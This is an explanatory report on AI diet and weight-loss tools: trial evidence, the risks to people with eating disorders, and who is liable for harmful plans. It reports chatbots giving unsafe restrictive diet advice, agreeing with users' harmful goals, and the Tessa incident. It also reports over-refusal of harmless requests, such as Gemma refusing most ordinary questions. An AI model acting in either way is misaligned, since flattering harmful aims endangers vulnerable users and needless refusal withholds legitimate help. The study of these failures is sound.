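The most promising result for generative AI comes from an online weight-loss boot camp in China. Catherine Tucker of MIT and Linyi Li of Singapore Management University studied 416 participants for three weeks in late 2024, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI shows effectiveness in aiding weight loss*. Everyone received diet tips and could join a group chat. Two of the three groups could also get an AI tool's feedback on photos of their meals, either privately or in front of the group.

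| Group | Average weight loss |
|---|---|
| No AI feedback | 0.97 kg |
| Private AI feedback | 1.43 kg |
| Public AI feedback | 1.36 kg |

The AI groups lost 0.4 to 0.5 kg more, which is a reasonable result for a cheap tool. But three weeks is too short to know whether they kept the weight off, and dropout rates differed between the groups, which can distort the averages. Participants who received private feedback sent their photographs to an administrator, so knowing that a person might see their meals could have influenced what they ate.

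*Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care*, a small study published in July 2026, combined AI with clinic visits. Patients who received AI feedback between appointments lost an average of 2.7 kg, compared with 1.6 kg for those who did not. Four patients in the AI group and two in the other group reached their weight goals. Blood sugar didn't change significantly in either group.

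Few studies have yet tested whether AI advice changes what people eat or how healthy they are. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management*, a review from September 2026, describes the evidence as substantially weaker for chatbots and generative tools than for structured digital programmes. Most of the evaluations it covers were small, short, non-randomised or focused on the technology.

### The AI-led diabetes prevention programme

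The Diabetes Prevention Program is a course of coaching on diet, exercise and weight for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but below the diabetic range. The original version cut new cases of diabetes by 58 percent, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (2026).

Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, compared an automated version with a human-led one. They randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes and overweight or obesity to one or the other for a year. To count as a success, a participant had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5 percent and do at least one of these:

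- lose at least 5 percent of their weight
- lose at least 4 percent and exercise for at least 150 minutes a week
- lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

The completion and weight-loss figures below come from a later review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

| | AI-led | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
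| Met the definition of success | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5 percent of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is no more than a set amount worse than the existing one. The researchers set that amount at 15 percentage points, which was generous. If the human coaches' true success rate was 32 percent, an app with a rate of 17 percent, about half as high, would have been just within the margin. The actual result was more convincing because it ruled out, at the usual level of confidence, a deficit of more than 8.2 points. For the same coaches' rate, the app's true rate could plausibly be as low as 24 percent.

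The app did about as well as the human coaches partly because more people started it. Timmerman Report points out that human coaches did slightly better among those who started. Assuming everyone who succeeded had started their assigned programme, 39 percent of starters succeeded with human coaches and 34 percent with the app. Comparing everyone referred is still the fairer test of a service, because people who never start a programme can't benefit from it.

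The 2025 trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either programme helped. An earlier trial suggests that some participants would have met the definition of success anyway. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes Alive-PD, an automated programme of emails, web pages and phone messages that also predates ChatGPT. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by an average of 0.26 points in people who used Alive-PD and by 0.18 in those who received only usual care. The drop with usual care is almost enough to count as a success in the 2025 trial.

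The app in that trial, Sweetch, was very different from a general chatbot. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) explain in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* that it used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards and penalties, to choose phone notifications for each user. It drew on the person's weight, meals, movement, location and calendar, and came with a digital scale. In the human-led programme, trained lifestyle coaches, who were not necessarily dietitians, held 16 weekly remote sessions and then less frequent ones.

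The AI may not have been the most useful part of the app. Participants most often said they were helped by the scale and by tracking their weight and activity, none of which requires AI. They opened the app on a median of 98 days out of about 330. Frequent users were more likely to succeed, but losing weight may also have encouraged people to open the app more often.

### What a coach adds to information

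Someone who learns that fibre is good for the heart still has to decide what to buy and cook. A nutrition counsellor helps them set a goal they can meet, such as adding a tin of beans to dinner on Mondays and Thursdays, and asks at the next session how it went. If the children refused to eat the beans, the counsellor and client can try lentil soup or wholemeal bread instead.

Dietitians can help adjust medicines as well as food. Moloney and colleagues describe them working with other clinicians to reduce or stop insulin and other diabetes drugs after a patient's diet changes.

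Accountability to another person is harder to automate. A client who has promised a dietitian to keep a food diary may fill it in partly to avoid arriving without one, but people can ignore a notification without disappointing anyone. Participants in the diabetes prevention trial valued human connection, and EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports that the researchers suggested including more social accountability in future systems.

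In a 2024 trial, researchers randomly assigned 400 adults with obesity to start treatment with an app, a wireless scale and a Fitbit, either alone or with a human coach (Medical Xpress, 2024). They soon stepped up treatment for anyone who was losing too little weight. Those who started without a coach were still at a disadvantage after six months, according to Jersey Evening Post.

Commercial data also suggest that human coaches help people lose more weight. *Does Access to Human Coaches Lead to More Weight Loss* compares about 65,000 users of a weight-loss app. Those with both AI and human coaches lost 2.12 kg in three months, while those with only AI coaches lost 1.22 kg, Michigan Ross reports. Users chose their own subscriptions, and those who chose a human coach may have been more determined. The researchers matched users on characteristics such as age, starting weight and app use, but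 couldn't match them on determination.

These results are compatible with those of the diabetes prevention trial. The 2024 trial and the app data show what happens when people have a coach in addition to technology. The diabetes trial replaced the coach with an app, and many people assigned to the coach never started or finished.

### Is an AI coach better than nobody?

Many people who could benefit from seeing a dietitian or joining a prevention programme never do. Nearly 100 million US adults have prediabetes, and fewer than 1 percent of those eligible take part in a diabetes prevention programme. Moloney and colleagues cite a survey of 215 US cancer centres that found one dietitian for every 2,308 patients. Almost a third of Australian adults have obesity, and most of those who do can't get medical nutrition therapy from a dietitian, according to *Improving Diet Quality of People Living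 With Obesity*.

US insurers consistently cover outpatient nutrition care only for adults with type 2 diabetes or chronic kidney disease, so other patients may have to pay for it themselves. Two bills in Congress, the MNT Act and the Treat and Reduce Obesity Act, would extend coverage. The Academy argues that wider coverage could save money, citing evidence that nutrition therapy reduces drug costs by $638 to $1,450 per patient a year, but it acknowledges that there is little research on cost-effectiveness.

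An AI coach doesn't have to match a dietitian to be useful to someone who would otherwise get no help. Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for a prevention programme. If human coaches reach ten of them and 32 percent succeed, about three people benefit. If an app reached 50 people and only 24 percent succeeded, the low end of the range consistent with the trial, there would be 12 successes. Even if half of those 12 people would have improved anyway, the app would still have helped six, more than the human coaches did.

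In Alive-PD, which compared an automated programme with usual care, fasting glucose fell by 5.2 mg/dL more with the programme. That is about the same as the 5.0 mg/dL benefit that Moloney and colleagues report for dietitians treating people with prediabetes. The figures come from different trials, so they don't show that the programme is as good as a dietitian, but they suggest that automated help can be much better than none.

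The assumption that an app would reach more people is weak, because digital prevention programmes already exist and participation is still below 1 percent. General chatbots have an advantage in reach, since about one in five US adults already use them for diet and fitness information. But Alive-PD and Sweetch set goals, tracked progress and sent reminders for months, while a person who asks ChatGPT for a menu may never return to the conversation. Evidence that a structured programme works therefore doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot, even though both use AI.

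Tundra Space, which republishes trial registrations, lists a trial in people with obesity that compares AI, a dietitian, and a dietitian who uses ChatGPT. It is due to finish on December 31, 2026. With only 21 participants, it will be able to detect only very large differences. To test whether a chatbot is better than no advice, researchers would also need a group that receives none.

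## What happens when the user has an eating disorder?

Diet advice that is sound for most people can worsen an eating disorder, and chatbots give it readily because they seldom ask who will follow it. Recent models refuse nearly all clearly dangerous requests, but they often miss signs of illness in questions about dieting or fitness that seem ordinary. No published study appears to have measured whether chatbots cause eating disorders or make them worse.

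An eating disorder is a diagnosable mental illness that affects how a person eats. People with anorexia nervosa severely restrict what they eat and usually fear gaining weight. People with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to undo the effects, while those with binge eating disorder binge without trying to undo them. Disordered eating is harmful eating behaviour, such as severe restriction, that doesn't meet the criteria for a diagnosis. Eating disorders are among the deadliest mental illnesses, and more than half of patients don't fully recover even with evidence-based treatment, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research*.

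### Why ordinary advice can do harm

Most dieters treat a daily calorie target as a rough guide and often go over it, but someone with anorexia may treat it as a limit and feel safer the further below it they stay. For *From Symptoms to Systems* (December 2025), Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 eating disorder experts, most of them clinicians or researchers. One said that people with anorexia may turn even information about a "normal" diet into rules. Patients also tend to lower their goal weight as they lose weight.

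Food rules do a different kind of harm in bulimia and binge eating disorder. Restriction makes people hungry and preoccupied with food, which makes a binge more likely. Guilt about the binge leads to stricter rules, and the cycle starts again. If someone tells a chatbot that they overate last night and it offers a stricter plan for today, the plan raises the risk of another binge.

The right advice can be the opposite of the usual advice. Brittany Matheson, a psychologist at Stanford, told Winecoff and Klyman that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis said a chatbot's answer might follow the guidelines and still be "just wrong for this population."

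Users often don't mention their eating disorder. Some are ashamed of it or want to keep it, and others don't believe they are ill, since restricting food feels like an achievement. Clinicians consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) said that such patients avoid ordinary care and may turn to AI for support that doesn't challenge their beliefs.

Body weight doesn't reveal the illness either. People with atypical anorexia have the symptoms of anorexia and have often lost a lot of weight, but they are not underweight. They can still become as medically unstable as someone who is visibly thin. If they give a chatbot their height and weight, it may recommend losing more weight. Sharon Maxwell, an activist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that weight-loss advice allowed her illness to go undiagnosed for 19 years and that she almost died.

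Children and teenagers are at particular risk. Nandini Datta, a clinical instructor at Stanford, said that casual dieting or a sudden change in exercise can quickly turn into extreme restriction at that age. This makes the low-calorie plans that chatbots wrote for 15-year-olds in the Istanbul study especially worrying.

### Compulsive exercise

Exercise can be a symptom too. People who exercise compulsively train through injury or illness, feel intense guilt when they miss a session, or exercise to earn the right to eat. The amount of exercise is a poor indicator of compulsion, because a marathon runner may train longer and still take a rest day without distress.

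Screening for heart disease won't detect an eating disorder, so a compulsive exerciser with no known disease or symptoms could pass it, ask a chatbot for a harder programme and get one. Winecoff and Klyman's experts listed estimates of calories burned and figures for "normal" exercise as general information that can be harmful. An AI coach connected to a watch can provide both throughout the day.

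Clinicians ask how the person feels when they can't train and whether they eat less on rest days. Clinicians usually stop exercise if the patient is medically unstable, and bring it back gradually as eating and health improve. A chatbot could ask the same questions before increasing someone's training.

### What clinicians do instead

A clinician who suspects an eating disorder may start with a short questionnaire. One of the best known, SCOFF, has five yes-or-no questions about vomiting, loss of control over eating, recent weight loss, feeling fat when others say one is thin, and whether food dominates one's life. Two or more yes answers suggest that the person needs a full assessment. The questionnaire can't diagnose the illness or rule it out, since people can deny their symptoms. The full assessment also covers mood, suicidal thoughts, exercise and physical health, and often includes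 a relative's account.

Clinicians also avoid arguing about numbers. Savannah Erwin, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, gave Winecoff and Klyman the example of a patient who asks why they need so many calories. A clinician might say that the patient seems unsure how to nourish themselves and ask what nourishment means to them, whereas a chatbot would usually explain the calories.

Medical staff check pulse, blood pressure, temperature, heart rhythm and the levels of salts in the blood to find dangers that the patient may not feel. Repeated vomiting can lower potassium enough to disturb the heart's rhythm at any body weight, but normal blood results don't prove that someone is safe.

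Eating more can also be dangerous at first. When a severely undernourished person increases their intake, insulin rises and the cells take phosphate, potassium and magnesium from the blood. Blood levels of these minerals can fall far enough to cause heart failure or seizures, a condition called refeeding syndrome. Hospital teams therefore test the blood frequently, give supplements and adjust the diet based on the results. They also avoid increasing food too slowly, because underfeeding prolongs the malnutrition.

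Someone who is severely undernourished and asks a chatbot for a weight-gain menu needs urgent medical care as well as food, so a menu alone is not enough, even if it is nutritionally complete.

Treatment usually involves a doctor, a therapist and a dietitian. The dietitian often plans regular meals and snacks, and may hide calorie counts from the patient. In family-based treatment for teenagers, parents take charge of meals at first. Many patients wait a long time for care because there are too few specialists.

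### Seven kinds of risk

Winecoff and Klyman sorted the risks their experts described into seven categories:

| Risk | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Generalised diet and health advice | Calorie estimates, "healthy" weight ranges and standard meal plans |
| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Practical help with clearly harmful practices |
| Supporting symptom concealment | Help with hiding the illness from relatives or clinicians |
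| Creating "thinspiration" | Images or text that glorify thinness or extreme weight loss |
| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Agreeing with a user's harsh view of themselves, or rating their looks |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Workouts or relaxation exercises that draw attention to particular body parts |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Suggesting that only thin, young, white women become ill |

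The first category is the hardest to police because the same answer helps many other users. Safety tests have often omitted it. Winecoff and Klyman note that an early benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, covered eating disorders but excluded dieting advice and negative body image.

Other risks come from features that developers might consider helpful. Matheson warned a team building a digital tool that relaxation exercises shouldn't direct patients' attention to their stomach or thighs. Chatbots also tend to agree with users, so a person who describes their body with disgust may get sympathy that confirms the description. A conversation can make the person feel worse even if each reply seems harmless.

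These categories are informed predictions. Winecoff and Klyman recruited experts through their own networks and did not estimate how often each problem occurs, but they did collect examples. In July 2025, xAI's Grok gave guidance on extreme weight loss to a user who had revealed an unhealthy intention. In November 2025, ChatGPT first encouraged a broader view of body image but then turned the user's attention back to their supposed flaw. Winecoff and Klyman don't give the version of either chatbot.

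### Early tests, including teenage users

In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested six AI tools with prompts about eating disorders. Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that 32 to 41 percent of the responses were harmful. Those tools are now obsolete, and CCDH asked them for harmful content, so the result is weak evidence of what happens in an ordinary conversation today.

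Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, looked at less extreme questions. Between December 2023 and January 2024, they questioned ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude-instant while posing as ten invented children aged 10 or 15. Some were curious about dieting, some were worried about their weight or looks, and two had a possible eating disorder.

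The chatbots were friendly, discouraged crash diets and suggested talking to a trusted adult or professional in all 20 conversations. But they recommended ways to eat less, and sometimes listed commercial diets for a child who had already given their age. They didn't ask for more information or direct anyone to a regulated service such as the National Health Service, even when a child wanted to lose weight secretly.

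Sheen and colleagues ran each script only once, so they could not estimate how often chatbots make these mistakes. The two models are also long out of date. Still, the conversations show how a chatbot can advise against dieting while giving dieting tips.

### How the wording changes the answer

In a June 2026 paper, Pucci and colleagues tested how what a user reveals affects AI models' answers. They combined contexts with requests to make 11,712 prompts. Neutral contexts included a wish to eat well, and risky ones included a disclosure of anorexia or a misleading reason for asking. The requests included neutral questions, such as whether the user can eat butter, and risky ones, such as asking for a very restrictive menu. The team ran the prompts through Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three small open-weight models from 2024.

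A clinician specialising in eating disorders then reviewed 268 answers. The table gives the percentage rated unsafe among answers that provided advice:

| Context and request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 4% | 32% | 30% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Risky context, neutral request | 91% | No advice given | 67% |
| Both risky | 68% | 0% | 90% |

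In the paper's headline figures, up to about 30 percent of answers to neutral requests were unsafe, compared with 68.2 percent in risky contexts. The second figure is based on only 22 answers from Qwen, 15 of which were unsafe, and the table includes both higher and lower results.

The clinician's sample contained no full refusals by Qwen, but an automatic count found that Qwen refused 70 percent of the prompts in which both parts were risky. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the count was wrong. If the count was right and the refusals were safe, only about 21 percent of all of Qwen's answers to those prompts were unsafe.

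The paper also puts the share of safe answers in the whole sample at 44.7 percent. The safe answers in its detailed results add up to more than half, so the lower figure probably leaves out refusals.

The clinician was one of the paper's authors, and no second clinician checked the ratings. The researchers cut off each answer at 256 tokens, or about 200 words, which may have removed some warnings. Pucci and colleagues did not test the leading commercial chatbots, which are much larger and have more safeguards.

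They also counted "food noise", meaning language that might feed intrusive thoughts about food, and found it in nearly every answer that gave advice. But their word lists include "broccoli", "eggs" and "fresh", so almost any menu would count. The clinician's ratings are better evidence of risk.

The comparison between prompts still shows that protection was weaker for less familiar diagnoses and that mentioning calories led to more numbers and restrictive language in the answer. A user who sounds healthy can also receive unsafe advice, as the second row of the table shows.

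### Leading models

The most detailed figures for leading models come from Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, first published in January 2026. They reused prompts from a later CCDH test, CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025), in which more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses about eating disorders, self-harm and drugs were harmful. Stamatis and colleagues sent each prompt as written, and again with an innocent-sounding reason for asking. These are the percentages of harmful answers about eating disorders:

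| Model | Original prompt | With a reason added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 80% |
| Kimi K2 | 38% | 91% |
| Ash | 8% | 18% |

Ash is a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers, including Stamatis. That is a reason for caution about Ash's lead, but it matters less for the comparison between GPT-5 and its successors, which suggests that a newer model isn't necessarily safer. The team tested the models directly, without any extra protections the consumer apps might have.

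On another test that used clearly unsafe requests, all these models responded appropriately almost every time. A developer could therefore report nearly perfect results on eating disorders even if its model fails on less obvious prompts.

Chatbots also run into problems in longer conversations. In May 2026 mpathic, a Seattle company, published a benchmark in which clinicians wrote and scored conversations containing both obvious and subtle signs of risk. All the models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, according to mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026). GeekWire reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score and the fewest harmful answers. GPT-5.2 was often supportive but the most likely to give risky information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled obvious signs of risk better than subtle ones.

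Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder of mpathic, told Axios (*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026) that models tend to agree with the user, which becomes a problem when the user's goal is harmful. AI companies pay mpathic to improve their models, so mpathic benefits from showing that the models need improvement. But its finding about subtle signs is consistent with tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI by Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit, which found that they consistently missed warning signs of teenagers' mental health conditions, including eating disorders.

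The companies have released newer models since these tests, and no published eating disorder test appears to cover them.

### Recognising a written case

Chatbots do much better when someone describes the symptoms and asks what is wrong. Linardon and Messer (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment*, gave ChatGPT-5.4 descriptions of a person with a restrictive eating disorder that differed only in the person's weight. They compared its answers with clinicians' answers from earlier research.

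| Person's weight | ChatGPT recognised a possible eating disorder | Clinicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% |
| Average | 100% | 21% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% |

ChatGPT recommended specialist treatment every time, and Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 gave similar results. The clinicians' scores show that professionals miss eating disorders in both thin and heavier patients, though heavier patients fare worst.

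These results are consistent with the poor ones because the written case contained the important facts. A user who wants a stricter diet may reveal only one symptom, and the chatbot has to notice it while answering a different question. The study suggests that leading models have enough knowledge to recognise an eating disorder, so developers may be able to improve the models' answers by making them check for one.

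### Accounts of benefit

Some people with eating disorders find chatbots helpful. Winecoff and Klyman describe a ten-day field study in which participants valued a private, nonjudgmental place to explain their experiences and think about their goals. The same chatbot sometimes supported dieting or drew attention to weight, and participants trusted it highly. Only 26 people took part, too few to show how common either experience is.

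Several of Winecoff and Klyman's experts thought chatbots might help people recognise early symptoms and consider treatment before they are ready to tell anyone. Chatbots may also help relatives. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review from October 2026, cites a study in which three language models gave generally accurate answers to parents' questions about teenage anorexia.

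The best evidence of benefit is for chatbots built specifically for eating disorders. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) note in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* that randomised trials found benefits from three such programs. One, ED ESSI, reduced eating disorder symptoms in people waiting for treatment. Another, Tessa, reduced young women's concerns about weight and shape, though its later public version went offline after giving diet tips.

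JEM, the program that Sharp and colleagues studied, follows prewritten conversations and can't generate a diet. The 122 Australian and 108 Canadian users who completed the main survey gave it average satisfaction scores of 76 and 79 out of 100. But these users chose to take the survey, and the researchers did not measure eating disorder symptoms. The findings don't show that a general chatbot can treat an eating disorder.

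### Should a chatbot refuse?

A chatbot that gives diet plans to everyone who asks will give them to some people with eating disorders, for whom the plans are dangerous. Refusing to discuss weight with anyone would avoid this, but it would fail the many people who could benefit from losing weight. Asking users questions first can reduce both errors but can't eliminate them.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a weight-loss plan and 50 of them have an eating disorder. Suppose also that a few screening questions identify 40 of those 50 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950.

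| Policy | People with an eating disorder who get a plan | Other people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 50 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 950 |
| Ask first and refuse anyone flagged | 10 | 95 |

The third policy looks much better, but it depends on honest answers. If half the people with an eating disorder hid their symptoms, 30 of them would still get a plan. Most of the people it refused would be healthy, so a flag should lead to a different conversation rather than an accusation.

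Refusal may also send people to worse sources. Sheen and colleagues warn that teenagers could turn to forums that promote eating disorders. Research on social media offers some support for this concern. Winecoff and Klyman describe Instagram users who got around restrictions on searches for such material and became more involved with it. Overly strict moderation has also removed posts that helped people recover.

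Even a polite refusal can be a poor answer. When Pucci and colleagues combined ordinary requests with a risky context, Gemma refused 94 percent of them. If someone with anorexia asks whether they can eat butter, a refusal could seem to confirm that butter is dangerous, but a simple yes may lead them to ask permission for every food. The clinician rated all the refusals safe, but other experts told the team that a referral alone may not help someone who is isolated and looking for support.

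Reducing harmful answers can also reduce useful ones. In a separate test by Stamatis and colleagues, Ash directly answered about 5 percent of the suicide-related questions that clinicians considered very low risk, while the three GPT-5 models answered all of them.

The most sensible compromise is for a chatbot to ask more questions before giving riskier advice. It could explain what a balanced meal contains without asking anything, but ask about health, eating behaviour and exercise before setting a calorie or weight target. If the answers suggested an eating disorder, it would stop giving numbers, continue the conversation and help the person find specialist care. Fainting, chest pain or severe weakness would require urgent medical help. Sheen and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which the chatbot changes its response as the user provides more information.

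This would inconvenience most users only slightly, and a dietitian would ask similar questions. It would still miss people who hide the illness or start a new conversation. No published trial appears to have compared graded answers with refusal or with ordinary chatbot answers.

### Do chatbots cause or worsen eating disorders?

In *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (December 6, 2026), Chatterjee and Rascoe reported for NPR, the US public radio network, that chatbots' advice could make eating disorders worse. The evidence supports this possibility but not a stronger claim. Stephanie Kile, a dietitian at the eating disorder programme Equip, told Science News Explores for *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* that some of her patients had turned to chatbots. Such accounts show that patients use chatbots, but not how those patients would have fared without them.

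To find out whether chatbot diet advice makes eating disorders worse, researchers would need to measure people's symptoms before they start using it and follow them for months or years. Comparing users with non-users isn't enough, because people whose illness is already getting worse may ask more questions about food. If heavier users later got worse more often than lighter users who had started with similar symptoms and dieting habits, that would be evidence of harm. Conversations donated by participants could show whether symptoms worsened after particular kinds of advice.

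A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. It could compare an ordinary chatbot with a safer version among people who already use chatbots, because it would be unethical to assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them. Clinicians would monitor both groups and step in if anyone deteriorated. If the safer version led to fewer symptoms or relapses, the ordinary chatbot's answers were probably doing harm that better design could prevent.

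Researchers could also study sudden product changes. If a company stopped giving calorie targets to teenagers in one country first, researchers could compare eating disorder symptoms there with those in similar countries before and after the change. They would have to account for other influences, such as social media and school closures.

No published study appears to have used any of these designs to test whether general chatbots cause or worsen eating disorders. Tests of individual answers can't settle the question, because a harmful answer may add little harm if the person would have found the same advice on a forum, and a reasonable calorie estimate could do serious damage to someone who asks for one before every meal.

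## Who is accountable when a plan causes harm?

A client harmed by a dietitian's careless advice can sue for damages and complain to a regulator or professional body. Someone harmed by a chatbot's diet plan has no established way to seek redress, because several organisations may have helped shape the plan, none of them holds a dietetics licence, and courts have barely begun to decide which laws apply. No lawsuit over a chatbot's diet plan appears to have been reported by December 2026. The best guides are the case of Tessa, an eating disorder charity's chatbot, and recent lawsuits over chatbots' advice on drugs and symptoms.

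### What a dietitian answers for

A dietitian who takes on a client owes them a duty of care. To win a malpractice claim, the client must show that the dietitian did less than a reasonably competent colleague would have done, and that the failure injured them. Other dietitians usually testify about what competent practice required. The dietitian's notes are often the main evidence, because they show whether the dietitian asked about medicines, past illnesses and eating behaviour.

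Professional liability insurance pays legal costs and any damages. UK dietitians must have this cover to stay on the register. In the US, employers often provide it, and dietitians in private practice usually buy their own. Insurance also protects clients, who might otherwise be awarded damages that the dietitian can't pay.

Professional discipline is separate from a lawsuit and doesn't require an injury. A regulator can restrict or end a dietitian's practice over a dangerous plan, even if the client never followed it, but it doesn't compensate clients.

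A dietitian who uses AI remains responsible for the advice. If a chatbot understates the potassium in a dialysis menu and the dietitian passes the menu on unchecked, the patient can still sue the dietitian. It is less clear how much checking is enough. In a letter to the US health department, the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and American Society for Nutrition (2026) pointed out that there is no harmonised federal framework on liability for AI decision tools that aren't medical devices, or on how far clinicians may rely on them. They asked the department to support trials of "safe harbors", which generally protect professionals who follow agreed rules.

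### Who controls a chatbot's advice?

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, general safeguards and warnings |
| App company | The model's instructions, the questions it asks first, its food data and its marketing |
| Clinic or charity that offers the chatbot | Who gets it, who supervises it and how staff handle complaints |
| User | What to disclose and whether to follow the plan |

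One company can have two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT.

The developer can fix a fault for millions of people at once, but may not know that an app company is using its model to write diets for kidney patients. The app company knows this and can easily add screening questions. A clinic has the strongest duty, because it has a professional relationship with the patient and often holds their medical record.

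Users are responsible for their own choices, but they can only disclose what they remember and realise is relevant. Alex Rawdin, for example, forgot to mention his kidney stones.

The organisations often agree in their contracts which of them will pay for a claim, but this usually doesn't stop an injured user from suing any of them.

### The case of Tessa

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft's team at Washington University in St. Louis created the chatbot Tessa after receiving funding in 2018 from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Tessa was meant to guide users through a course on body image using prewritten replies. Cass, a mental health chatbot company, operated it.

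KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* describes a study in which researchers found that the original Tessa program sometimes reinforced harmful behaviour. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user replied, "Don't eat," and Tessa congratulated them. The researchers fixed some of these problems.

In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could produce replies that no expert had written. In October that year, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said this reply was prewritten and didn't involve generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. Rauws also described a second incident, in early 2023, that did involve the new feature. NEDA's chief executive,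 Liz Thompson, said she didn't know which incident he meant.

NEDA was then preparing to close its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the previous year, and to promote Tessa in its place. Managers told volunteers that the growing number of crisis contacts had increased the charity's legal risk and insurance premiums. The helpline was also overwhelmed, and replies to messages could take six to 11 days.

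In late May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell asked Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), how it supported people with eating disorders. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed. NEDA disabled Tessa indefinitely on May 30.

| Organisation | Role | Its account | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
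| Washington University team | Designed the original | It designed a program that couldn't generate answers | The public version of its program went offline |
| Cass | Operated and changed Tessa | NEDA's contract covered the upgrade | It apologised |
| NEDA | Funded and offered Tessa | It neither knew of the change nor approved it | It apologised and lost its planned replacement for the helpline |

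No lawsuit or official penalty over Tessa's advice appears to have been reported. Maxwell was testing the program, and without an injury she would have little to claim for.

If a user had been hurt, Cass and NEDA would both have been plausible defendants. Cass upgraded Tessa and ran the service. NEDA promoted Tessa to people with eating disorders and had known since October 2022 that it could give diet advice, so not knowing about the upgrade would have been only a partial defence. The researchers would have had a stronger defence against a claim over the generated advice, because Cass had altered their program. Their trial had found benefits from the original version, but this gave NEDA little evidence that the new version was safe.

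### Is a chatbot practising dietetics without a licence?

Licensing laws generally restrict who may give individual advice for pay. The best-known case on nutrition is the Eleventh Circuit's *Heather Kokesch Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022). Del Castillo sold health coaching in California, where she needed no licence, and continued after moving to Florida in 2015. She had a certificate from an online school but not the education or experience to qualify as a dietitian in Florida.

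Del Castillo's clients completed a form about their health, including serious illnesses and recent changes in weight, and she told anyone with drastic weight loss to see a doctor. In 2017 a licensed dietitian complained about her to the state of Florida. An investigator posed as a client, and Del Castillo had to pay a $500 fine and $254.09 in costs. The state didn't need to show that her advice had harmed anyone.

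Del Castillo sued, arguing that the First Amendment protected her advice as free speech. The appeals court disagreed. It followed its earlier decision about interior designers and held that Florida was regulating professional conduct, with only an incidental effect on speech. The dietitians' association welcomed the ruling, which also applies in Georgia and Alabama (Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, *Florida Licensure Decision*, 2022).

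Florida's nutrition licensing law would be hard to use against a chatbot company. It covers only paid work, so a free chatbot may fall outside it. Since a 2020 change, the law has also let unlicensed people give nutrition advice for pay, as long as they don't call themselves dietitians or nutritionists and the client isn't under a doctor's direct care for a condition that requires nutrition treatment. Obesity and weight loss don't count as such conditions. Even if the law applied to software, this exemption would probably cover an ordinary weight-loss plan, but not a menu for someone on dialysis.

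California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies from implying that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed health professional. A diet chatbot that introduces itself as a registered dietitian could break this law, but one that gives a dangerous plan without claiming a qualification would not.

Seven states have banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). These bans concern mental health care, so they might affect a chatbot that offers to treat anorexia but probably not one that writes menus.

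### What *Chiles v. Salazar* changed

The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) has weakened the reasoning behind the Florida decision. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who used only conversation, challenged the state's ban on trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The court held, by eight votes to one, that Colorado could not turn her words into conduct by calling them treatment. It also found that the ban discriminated by viewpoint, because it allowed counsellors to support a client's identity but not to help the client change it.

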